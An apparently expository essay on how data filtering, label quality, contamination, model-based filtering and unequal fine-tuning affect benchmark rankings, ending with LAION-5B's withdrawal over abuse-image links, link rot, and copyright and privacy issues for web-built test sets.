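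Studies of language models have looked at much larger amounts of computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that, with computation C, the best share of text to keep grows in proportion to C^0.25 for one collection of web text and C^0.14 for another. Ten times as much computation would justify keeping 1.8 times as much text from the first collection and 1.4 times as much from the second. At 10²³ operations, the predicted optimum was the top 30% of the first and the top 10% of the second.

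*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further, concluding that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. It estimates that an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) may become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations. That is ten million times the 10²³ above, so we can infer little from it about models trained with ordinary amounts of computation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in the best threshold after allowing for random variation, and suggests that the other 2025 study found one because it relied on extrapolation. The loss of value from repeating data is well established, but nobody can yet say reliably how much to loosen a filter for a given increase in computation.

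### Buying labels on a budget

Sometimes a researcher can buy better labels, so good data doesn't have to run out. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this case with language models that answer yes-or-no questions. They priced correct labels at $1 each and labels from a small, less reliable model at $0.10. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

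| Budget | Best accuracy (%) | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Cheap labels as a share of spending (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77 | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82 | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87 | 0% | 0% |

If a small budget buys either 17 correct labels or 170 unreliable ones, the unreliable ones are better because 17 labels are too few to learn from. Once the budget reaches thousands of dollars, the model has learned all it can from unreliable labels and needs correct ones to improve further.

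A larger budget favours quality here, whereas it favoured quantity in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. Their extra budget allowed more training but no more good pairs, so repeating the good pairs eventually helped less than using new, lower-quality ones. Mallen and Belrose could use their extra budget to buy as many correct labels as they wanted, and the cheap labels stopped being useful first. In both cases, the next dollar or hour of computing is best used on whichever data would improve the model most at that point.

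When labels are used for testing rather than training, one cheap label per image remains the best choice at any budget under Dorner and Hardt's conditions. A model trained on cheap labels may learn their mistakes, and adding more such labels is not guaranteed to correct this.

### When scale wins and when curation wins

More web images are better for training than cleaner ones when a strict filter would leave so few that the model trains on each one dozens of times. They are also better when labelling errors are scattered rather than repeated, and when the model has to recognise things that are rare on the web, which filters tend to discard. For a small dataset, even a mild filter can do more harm than good, as happened with the English-only captions.

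Cleaner or better-chosen images work better than more images when there is only enough computation for a few passes over the good ones, when the purpose is narrow and known in advance, as with EntityNet's species, or when many captions share the same mistake. Otherwise, a moderate filter usually works better than a very strict or very loose one, and the researcher has to find the right strictness by experiment.

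By this reasoning, ImageNot may be smaller than it should be for training. Its training recipes repeat the same 1,000 images per class up to 600 times. For most classes, LAION-5B has many more images whose captions match the class slightly less well. Adding some of these images might make ImageNot better for training. However, the half-lives measured for CLIP may not apply to ordinary classifiers, because their training recipes distort each image differently on every pass.

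## Ranking models that were already trained on the web

In the ImageNot experiment, every architecture started from random weights and learned from the same million images. Researchers rarely compare models that way now. CLIP, its successors and chatbots that accept images each learned from a different collection of web data, and researchers usually test them without further training.

If one design beats another on ImageNot, the cause must be the design, its training recipe or chance, because both were trained on the same data. A pretrained model, however, may beat another simply because of its training data, so Salaudeen and Hardt haven't shown that a web-built test set ranks pretrained models correctly. This distinction seems to matter, because when ImageNet was relabelled in 2026, the only models that swapped ranks had been trained on different kinds of data.

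### Test images in the training data

A web-built test set comes from the same web as the training data, so a model may already have seen some of the test images. Researchers call this contamination. It can change the order because it helps only the models that saw the images. Suppose model A recognises 60% of new images and model B 58%. B's training data included a tenth of the test images, and it gets 95% of those right. B then scores

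0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 95 = 61.7%

and overtakes A.

Copies don't have to be exact to have this effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes several ways information about a test can reach a model. Samples from one source can end up in both the training and the test data, as when a shop's website shows the same shoe from two angles. A test sample can also be a near-duplicate of a training sample, such as a cropped or resized copy of an image, which a search for exact matches will miss. In *Soft Contamination*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in text, where training data contain reworded test questions. They point out that a contaminated score is a biased estimate of how a model does on new kinds of data.

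When they released CLIP, Radford and colleagues measured contamination by searching its training data for near-copies of images from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and removing the copies rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. One of the largest overlaps, 21.5%, was in a test of guessing the country where a photograph was taken. That overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, and the captions of the copied images often didn't mention the country.

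The program that labelled ImageNot took the labels from captions in LAION-5B, so a model trained on LAION-5B may have seen a test image together with the words that determined its label, even when that label is wrong. ImageNot is safe for comparing model designs when each is trained from scratch on ImageNot's own training images, but it is a poor test for models trained on LAION.

### Filters that favour related models

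Using one model to choose test images may favour similar models. Because LAION was filtered with CLIP, a photograph that CLIP wrongly scores as a poor match for its caption is likely to be missing. Similar models probably make many of the same errors, so a test drawn from LAION leaves out some of the images they would get wrong.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 correctly captioned images. Model A resembles the filter and model B does not.

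| | Images | A gets right | B gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the filter | 800 | 640 (80.0%) | 610 (76.3%) |
| Removed by the filter | 200 | 60 (30.0%) | 110 (55.0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70.0%) | 720 (72.0%) |

B is the better model, but A leads by 3.75 points on the images in the test set.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works out when this happens. If a filter removes a share W of the images, then

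lead on all = (1 − W) × lead on kept + W × lead on removed

The order reverses if the lead is smaller on the removed images than on the kept ones by more than

(lead on kept) / W

In the example, this break-even value is 3.75 / 0.2 = 18.75 points, and A's lead drops by 28.75 points, from 3.75 to −25. The larger the share removed, the smaller the change needed to reverse the order. LAION's filter removed about 90% of pairs, but many of those had unsuitable captions and would never have belonged in a test. Applying the formula to ImageNot requires knowing how many correctly captioned images the filter removed.

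Li also checked how much of their original population ten widely used non-image benchmarks leave out. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of it, and the full population was not available for the other three. Five of the ten had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe.

For one of them, WN18RR, Li could measure the effect on the order of models. WN18RR tests whether a model can fill in missing relations between WordNet synsets, and it covers 41,105 of the 112,199 synsets that have such relations. Li trained models on the full set and let them choose among all the synsets. The score is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Only one of 15 pairs of models switched order. DistMult led ConvE by 0.0057 on the benchmark's synsets, but ConvE led by 0.0104 on all of them.

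Even that reversal disappeared under another common score, and also when Li adjusted the added synsets to match the benchmark's mix of common and rare synsets. Li also did not correct for having tested 15 pairs. Leaving out more than half of a population can evidently have little effect on a ranking. But these exclusions followed a fixed rule, whereas CLIP's filter depends on what is easy for one model.

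The best measurements of filtering by models come from language benchmarks, where the bias usually runs the other way, against the models that did the filtering. Some benchmark builders have a panel of models try each question and drop the questions that too many models answer correctly. Suppose model A is on a panel of four, and a question stays if fewer than two of them get it right. When exactly one of the other three is right, the question is dropped if A is right and kept if A is wrong, so being on the panel can only hurt A's score.

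Li found that this penalty extends beyond the answers used for filtering. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, panel members were also at a disadvantage when they were prompted in a different format. When half the panel came from one line of models, models from that line that were not on the panel also did slightly worse. Li also cites an earlier study in which the ranking of models depended on which model did the filtering.

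Filtering questions with a model can therefore affect how related models rank, but the effect may be small. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Its builders filtered questions using a panel of models in which descendants of Llama 2 had half the votes. The ranking of models on the questions they kept changed more than chance and difficulty would explain, mainly among models that scored little better than guessing and among descendants of Llama 2. Li could not establish that any panel member had switched order with an unrelated model.

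CLIP did better on LAIONet than models trained on ImageNet did. This may be because Shirali and Hardt used CLIP to choose the captions, or because CLIP's training data were more varied. A researcher could separate these explanations by building the test set twice, with two unrelated filters, and checking whether models related to each filter rank higher on the version built with it.

### Practice on the test task

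Models also differ in how much they were trained on the kind of task a test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It can happen without any test item appearing in the training data. Developers may, for example, add multiple-choice questions because many benchmarks use them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test data as malpractice, but not training on the test task. Even so, it distorts comparisons between models.

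Newer language models score higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, this difference disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for training on the test task, so the newer models' advantage had come from better preparation for the test.

Image models can differ in the same way. EntityNet's model was better than a much larger one at naming species but worse at matching longer captions. A test with many bird classes would therefore rank the two differently from a test with complicated scenes, even without contamination.

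### Giving every model the same preparation

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tries to remove this difference by training every model on the test task before scoring it. The study uses 61 language models from six families, with 70 million to about 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that come with their own training data. The benchmarks cover general language skills, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine.

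Zhang and colleagues first scored every model as released. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all. They trained each copy for five passes over at most 50,000 examples. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. To save memory, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

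The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 24% of the pairs of models in opposite orders, and 0.76 means that they do so for 12%.

The agreement between some benchmarks changed far more than the average. NQ-Open consists of questions people typed into Google, and QQP tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing. The correlation between the released models' rankings on these two benchmarks was −0.04 before fine-tuning and 0.75 after.

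Chance differences between models with similar scores don't explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues counted models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, the average still rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

Fine-tuning might have created the agreement by making all the models alike, rather than revealing an order that already existed. Zhang and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. They used 2025 text from Wikipedia, arXiv and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which the models could not have trained on because they were released earlier. For base models, which have had no further training as chatbots, perplexity before fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, so the order was largely present beforehand. For models already trained to follow instructions, the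 correlation was only 0.51.

(Collecting new material in this way would also help with images, although people often repost old photographs, so a recent upload date doesn't prove that an image is new.)

### How much of the agreement is size

The 61 models differ in size by a factor of about 200, and larger models usually do better on almost any test. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average correlation among models of similar size:

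| Parameters (billions) | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| all 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning improves agreement between benchmarks in every group, but agreement on the larger models remains poor. A correlation of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank 36% of model pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 50% for random rankings. Someone choosing between two models of about 7 billion parameters would still learn little from a single benchmark.

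A further analysis by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They reduced each model's 24 scores to the one number that best accounts for the differences between models. This number explained 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% after, and it was higher for models originally trained with more computation. Differences in size may also explain part of the agreement between ImageNet and ImageNot.

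The choice of benchmarks may also have raised the average. Zhang and colleagues began with 37 that had enough training data. They dropped seven of the nine in which a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, because these are too hard for small models and take a lot of compute, as base models often keep writing until they reach the length limit. They dropped another because its ranking of the models was the reverse of nearly all the others, which they attributed to an unusual prompt. They also dropped five on which over a fifth of the models had not improved with fine-tuning, so the 0.76 average covers only benchmarks on which fine-tuning improved most models.

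Equal fine-tuning doesn't always make rankings agree. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt also fine-tuned all their image models, but the ranking of the better ones on practical datasets still had little relation to their ranking on ImageNet. This may be partly because those models were close in quality, but Zhang and colleagues' result comes only from language models, and it would be rash to assume it holds for images.

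### Potential and the model as released

Train-before-test measures how well a model can perform after fine-tuning, which is what a hospital needs to know if it plans to fine-tune a model on its own scans. Someone who sends photographs to a chatbot uses the model as released, so its potential after fine-tuning doesn't help them. For that person, the developer's work in preparing the model to answer questions is part of the product.

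Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting both rankings. An intermediate option, putting five solved examples in the prompt, raised the average correlation to 0.61, a smaller improvement than fine-tuning gave. Fine-tuning takes more compute, and it is impossible when a company doesn't allow it or a benchmark has no training data. ImageNot has training data, so researchers could fine-tune open image models on it before comparing them. However, this would also teach every model ImageNot's systematic label errors, and models that had already seen the test images would keep that advantage.

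The result also depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from different collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, varied by over 16 percentage points depending on the collection. If each model improves most with a different collection, the choice of training data could determine which model ranks first.

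Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one labelled example. A model is first trained on that example to learn the format. It then answers each test question several times and is rewarded for answers that match its majority answer. The correct answers to these questions are not used. To check that models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a test and scored them on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same.

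Wang and Heckel used their procedure on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The published scores of these versions were an average of 27 points higher than the original's. After all the models had gone through the procedure, the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage. The published scores come from separate papers, so differences in testing may account for some of the 27 points.

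Preparing models equally also changes developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, treats a benchmark as a game between developers who can train their models for the test. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, a train-before-test protocol has exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by their underlying quality.

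### How far benchmarks agree on the order

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 released language models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely differed from the median model, and four on which scores seemed to depend on the format of the answers. On one of the latter four, Llama 2 70B produced no answers that the scoring program could read, so its score didn't measure whether it could solve the problems.

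On the remaining 48, the models' rankings agreed more between benchmarks for the same ability than between benchmarks for the same safety concept, with an average rank correlation 0.29 higher. With summarisation left out, benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed as well as benchmarks for the same ability. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, so this agreement may again largely reflect size and general quality, a common factor that Desai and colleagues did not remove.

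Safety rankings can depend on what a benchmark's builders count as good behaviour. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests that penalise refusing harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. One kind of test measures caution and the other measures excessive caution, so the negative correlation isn't a fault in either.

Desai and colleagues estimated that two benchmarks' agreement rises more when they share a scoring format (coefficient 0.28) than when they share a concept (0.14). Two image tests built from web data could therefore disagree simply because one scores a model's choice from a list of classes and the other uses a language model to judge the model's free descriptions.

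Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, found a more extreme case with a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions on a given topic. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked almost last on questions about the same religion from HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the best continuation of a text. Tests on the same topic can therefore rank models very differently, though this example doesn't show whether the change in format or the change in questions caused the drop.

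Other studies also find large changes in rank. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models moved by an average of six to seven places between tests of common sense and the practical tasks that such tests might predict. Some of them had been trained to follow instructions and others had not, so unequal preparation is a likely cause. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different safety tests and scoring methods. Models in the middle of the ranking moved most, and one that had been fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places.

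Even within one benchmark, the choice of questions can change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 100 sets of 1,000 questions under each of four rules for mixing subjects, and found that the mix could change which model came first. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) kept the mix of subjects and difficulty fixed and chose questions that favour no family of models. On five benchmarks, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the five, models with nearly equal scores changed places more often than they did with randomly chosen questions. They recommend that anyone who reports a lead of less than one point also show that it holds when the questions change.

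## The withdrawal of LAION-5B, and test images nobody has checked

A benchmark's results can change when its test items are replaced or disappear. ImageNot's images come from LAION-5B, a dataset of web links rather than image files. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023, so it was no longer officially available when Salaudeen and Hardt published ImageNot a few months later.

### What Stanford found and LAION removed

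In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel mainly checked images against child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images. A hash is a short code computed from an image, so a program can recognise a known image without anybody looking at it. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or slightly altered copies. Thiel then searched for similar images and used classifiers to find others not yet on any list.

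The Stanford researchers did not view the images. They reported their matches to a US child-protection organisation, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). The search covered about 32 million of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries. The researchers thought 1,008 was probably "a significant undercount" (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023).

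LAION (2023) took down its datasets, including LAION-400M, when the press reported the findings. Stanford advised anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, according to Fortune (2023).

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset. LAION had compared the hashes of its images with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford's report, without opening any of them.

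LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper bound because many of them were probably dead. Stanford's view that 1,008 was an undercount and LAION's upper bound can both be right, because LAION's figure covers only images already on the lists. Even for those, it may be too low, because LAION compared exact hashes, which don't match resized copies. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, and LAION found only 1,714 matches for them. Nobody knows how many abuse images LAION-5B linked to in total.

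LAION also removed images that had suspicious captions and that an automatic classifier had rated as very probably unsafe. This removed 65 million pairs, and a stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million. LAION says Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original, so these filters account for only part of the difference.

### What this means for ImageNot

Salaudeen and Hardt discuss Thiel's findings. To keep harmful images out of ImageNot, they used a language classifier to drop unsuitable class names and relied on LAION's safety filter for the images. They did not inspect every image.

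A filter on class names can't detect an abusive image with a harmless caption. LAION's safety scores are more useful, because they depend on the image itself. LAION found that the overwhelming majority of the abuse images it identified had scores above 0.99, where 1 means certainly unsafe.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the risk without any filter. A random sample of 1.1 million pairs from LAION-5B, the size of ImageNot, would contain

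1,100,000 × 2,236 / 5,850,000,000 ≈ 0.42

of the links that LAION removed. The chance of at least one would be about one in three. The filters should have made it much smaller for ImageNot, but the calculation also leaves out images that were on no list. Possessing even one such image is a crime in many countries.

Salaudeen and Hardt provide ImageNot's class names, a description of their procedure and their code. Anyone who uses these to rebuild the dataset now will get different images, because the source has changed and many links no longer work. For the same reasons, *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had to draw its sample from Re-LAION and check that each link still worked.

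### How fast the links die

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of LAION-400M made in September 2022, about a year after the dataset's release, that contained 90.7% of the original pairs. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead a little over a year after that dataset's release.

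*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) gives a more recent figure for CommonPool, reporting that 98.3 million of 128 million images (77%) were still accessible. CommonPool is the pool of links behind DataComp. It dates from 2023 and draws on the same web archive as LAION.

These figures suggest a loss of roughly 10% a year. LAION-5B is a year older than CommonPool, so it has probably lost at least a quarter of its images by now. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) examined 24 other web datasets, with over 270 million links, and found more than 20% of the content gone.

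A working link may no longer lead to the original image. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those files were unchanged, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many of the changes may be harmless, such as a new size or file format, but a researcher would have to compare the pictures to know.

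Test sets have already lost images to dead links. CountBench tests whether models can count objects in 540 hand-checked images from LAION-400M. By July 2024, a public copy had image data for only 490 of them, according to *PaliGemma* (2024). *CountCLIP* (2024) describes asking CountBench's creators for the missing images, which they still had but could not share under their company's policy.

### Comparing models when the test set changes

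The test images lost to dead links are probably not a random sample. A shop may delete its product photographs when it stops selling a shoe, while an encyclopaedia may keep its pictures for decades. If the losses were random, they would do little damage, because losing 24% of ImageNot's 100,000 test images would raise the standard error of a 60% score only from 0.15 to 0.18 points.

Here is an invented example in which the images that disappear are harder than the rest. Accuracies are in per cent:

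| | Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still online | 76,000 | 63.2 | 62.2 |
| Gone | 24,000 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Original test set | 100,000 | 60.0 | 59.0 |

Model A's developers published a score of 60.0% when all the images were available. Model B came out later, so its developers could test it only on the remaining images, where it scored 62.2%. B seems to be 2.2 points better than A, although it is a point worse on both the remaining images and the missing ones.

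Running model A again on the remaining images would solve the problem, if its developers have released it. With ImageNot, the training images change too, so a fair comparison means training every design again. Salaudeen and Hardt estimate that training their models on ImageNot took about 800 GPU hours.

A rebuilt ImageNot would also have different labels. The original procedure takes the 1,100 images in each class whose captions best match the definition. If 24% of the links are dead, it has to go down to about the 1,450th caption to find 1,100 working ones, and the later captions match less well. A new random split could also put some of the old test images into the new training set, which would give a model trained on the rebuilt version an unfair advantage on the old test set.

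The nine designs would probably rank in the same order after a rebuild, since their order stayed the same under the much larger change from ImageNet to ImageNot. But designs with similar accuracy might change places, and scores from the original and rebuilt versions would not be comparable.

### 80 Million Tiny Images and ImageNet's classes for people

Another large image collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, was withdrawn before LAION-5B. Researchers had built it in the 2000s by entering WordNet's nouns into image search engines. In 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs, its creators withdrew it and asked people to delete their copies. They said the dataset was too large, and its 32-pixel images too small, for anyone to review it reliably by hand.

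CIFAR-10 is a subset of that collection whose labels people had checked, and researchers still use it. Its images come as files rather than links, so results from different years are based on the same pictures.

People had checked ImageNet's images too, but this did not prevent harm. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that the full database once had 2,832 classes for people. Some class names were abusive terms taken from WordNet. Others, such as "debtor" and "snob", described traits that nobody can see in a photograph. Prabhu and Birhane found pornography and underage nudity in the database. ImageNet's workers had not judged whether anyone should apply such labels to a stranger's photograph, or whether the person in it had agreed to be in the database.

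In 2021, ImageNet's creators released a version with only 158 of its classes for people. The 1,000-class competition set kept its classes, only three of which are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But 17% of its images show at least one face, often in the background. In 2022, its creators added a version with blurred faces, and models lost very little accuracy on it.

Withdrawing a dataset does not stop people from using it. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models trained on some version of ImageNet, all from a popular software library. Of these, 24 used the full database from 2011, which is no longer on the official website. Only one used the 2021 revision, although 20 of the models were newer than the revision.

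### Copyright and privacy

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that LAION-5B links to millions of copyrighted images, which has led to several lawsuits. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to check whether it matched its caption. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because German law lets non-commercial researchers copy works for automated analysis.

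The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It found that a second exception, which extends to commercial users, also applied. Rights holders can opt out of that exception, but only in machine-readable form, and the court was not convinced that the wording on the stock-photo website met this requirement in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

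Both rulings concern the copy that LAION made to check the picture. They don't settle whether a company may train a commercial model on such pictures, or whether a researcher may publish them as a benchmark. The German research exception allows sharing copies with a defined group for joint research, and with individuals who check the quality of the research. That would help someone verifying ImageNot's results, but it doesn't cover a public download.

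Publishing links avoids distributing the pictures, but it passes some of the legal responsibility to whoever downloads them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* points out that downloaders have to follow each website's terms themselves.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool. It estimates that at least 136,000 of the dataset's images show people's résumés, and that CommonPool's face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces. The paper argues that the law should not treat personal information as free to use just because it is on a public web page.

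A benchmark's maintainers must therefore be able to delete images, even though a fair comparison requires a fixed test set. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION said that European law required the immediate deletion of the abuse images. Maintainers could manage such deletions by numbering each version of the test set and rerunning earlier models on it.

### Ranking models and keeping images

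Whether unchecked images can be used to rank models is a separate question from whether anyone may keep and share them. Removing 2,236 links from 5.85 billion would hardly affect any ranking, so a correct ranking doesn't show that a dataset is safe or legal. The objections to LAION-5B also don't show that ImageNot's ranking of its nine designs is wrong.

Checking images for safety is also different from checking their labels, and it need not make the classes less varied. A safety reviewer has no reason to remove an oddly shaped pillow or a mushroom in a frying pan. At five seconds per image, one person could look through ImageNot's 100,000 test images in about 140 hours. Hash matching would remove most known abuse images before the reviewer saw them. The million training images would take ten times as long, still far less than checking all of LAION-5B.

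Safe images can still be impossible to share, as CountBench shows. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection of copyright-free images whose maintainers store the files themselves instead of relying on links. A benchmark built from it could keep the same images for years, apart from necessary deletions. However, public-domain images are not a random sample of the web, so the benchmark would need a separate test of whether model architectures developed for ImageNet still rank in the same order.
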